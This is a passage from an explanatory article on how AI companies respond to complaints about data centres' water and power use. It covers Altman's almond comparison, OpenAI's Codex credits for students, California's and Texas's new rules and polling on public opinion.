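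The almond is a much better comparison than the human, though. Nobody has to eat almonds, and growing one takes water that the farmer could have left in the ground or used on another crop. Altman also gave a number that others could try to check. He compared one product with another, so nobody could accuse him of putting a value on a child.

### Local benefits and payment

Companies also offered benefits to the communities where they build. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI gave eligible students in Ohio, Georgia and Michigan credits for Codex, its coding tool. Those are three of the states where it is building data centres. The credits may be useful to students who want to program, but they are also free samples of OpenAI's product, and they don't help other residents whose electricity bills have gone up.

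Paying for the power lines and water pipes that a data centre needs answers the complaint about bills more directly. This stopped being voluntary in California on 21 September, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed seven bills that require operators to disclose their water use, cover the cost of grid upgrades and go through more environmental review, as Maxwell (2026) reports in *Newsom Signs Seven New Laws Regulating Data Centers Amid Statewide Backlash*. LAist's *Newsom clamps down on California data centers* (2026) describes the signing as a turn away from his earlier vetoes under growing public pressure. The laws also give local communities more control over the electricity, land and water that data centres use, according to CBS News' *California enacts data center laws giving communities more control over facilities*.

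Two water bills by Assemblymember Diane Papan were awaiting Newsom's decision in early September. LAist reported that one, Assembly Bill 2619, would make data centre operators state their water sources and use, under penalty of perjury, whenever they apply for or renew a business licence or permit. AB 2619 passed the state senate by 30 votes to 9 and was almost identical to the bill Newsom had vetoed a year earlier. The other bill would stop local governments from approving a new or expanded data centre unless the developer discloses its water plans and pays the full cost of any new pipes, treatment or storage. Technology and business groups opposed both bills.

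A penalty for perjury is a far stronger incentive than the $500 fine that Texas had threatened for ignoring its survey. Texas also became stricter in August, when Governor Greg Abbott ordered regulators to scrutinise data centres before letting them connect to the state's grid. Neither state's rules would help anyone confirm Altman's almond comparison, because they cover buildings rather than individual queries.

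### Which approach persuades people

By then, AI companies had tried three ways of answering questions about resources. The table gives an example of each and lists legally required payment separately.

| Approach | Example | Who can check it | Complaint it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing measurements | Google's 2025 figures for Gemini | Outsiders can examine the method, but Google holds the data | Secrecy, and exaggerated claims about single queries |
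| Offering a comparison | 38,000 queries to an almond | Only OpenAI | Exaggerated claims about single queries |
| Promising local benefits | Codex credits for students | The people who receive them | That the neighbours get nothing |
| Paying for infrastructure | Grid upgrades under California's new laws | Regulators | Higher bills |

The best examples of the first approach came in the summer of 2025, when Google and Mistral published their figures. Companies did not release enough after February 2026 for Ren and Kiparsky to check a single sentence of Altman's in September. Some executives avoided the subject of resources and talked about the future instead. Tangermann describes Meta's Mark Zuckerberg as promising a life of leisure in which nobody has to work, a promise ill suited to people who are worried about losing their jobs.

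Neither poll shows which approach works best. Gallup and Pew asked people what they thought of data centres, not whether a company's argument had changed their minds. The count of blocked projects doesn't show this either, because residents were judging the projects as well as the publicity. A proper test would present a measurement, a comparison or an offer to pay to separate but similar groups of residents, and then compare how their opinions changed.

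Pew found that 67% of people who had heard a lot about data centres thought they were mostly bad for household energy costs. That should worry anyone who agrees with Altman that the problem is poor communication. Many of these people had presumably heard about data centres from opponents, so better publicity might still help. But they may also have understood the companies' case and concluded that they would be paying for the data centres.
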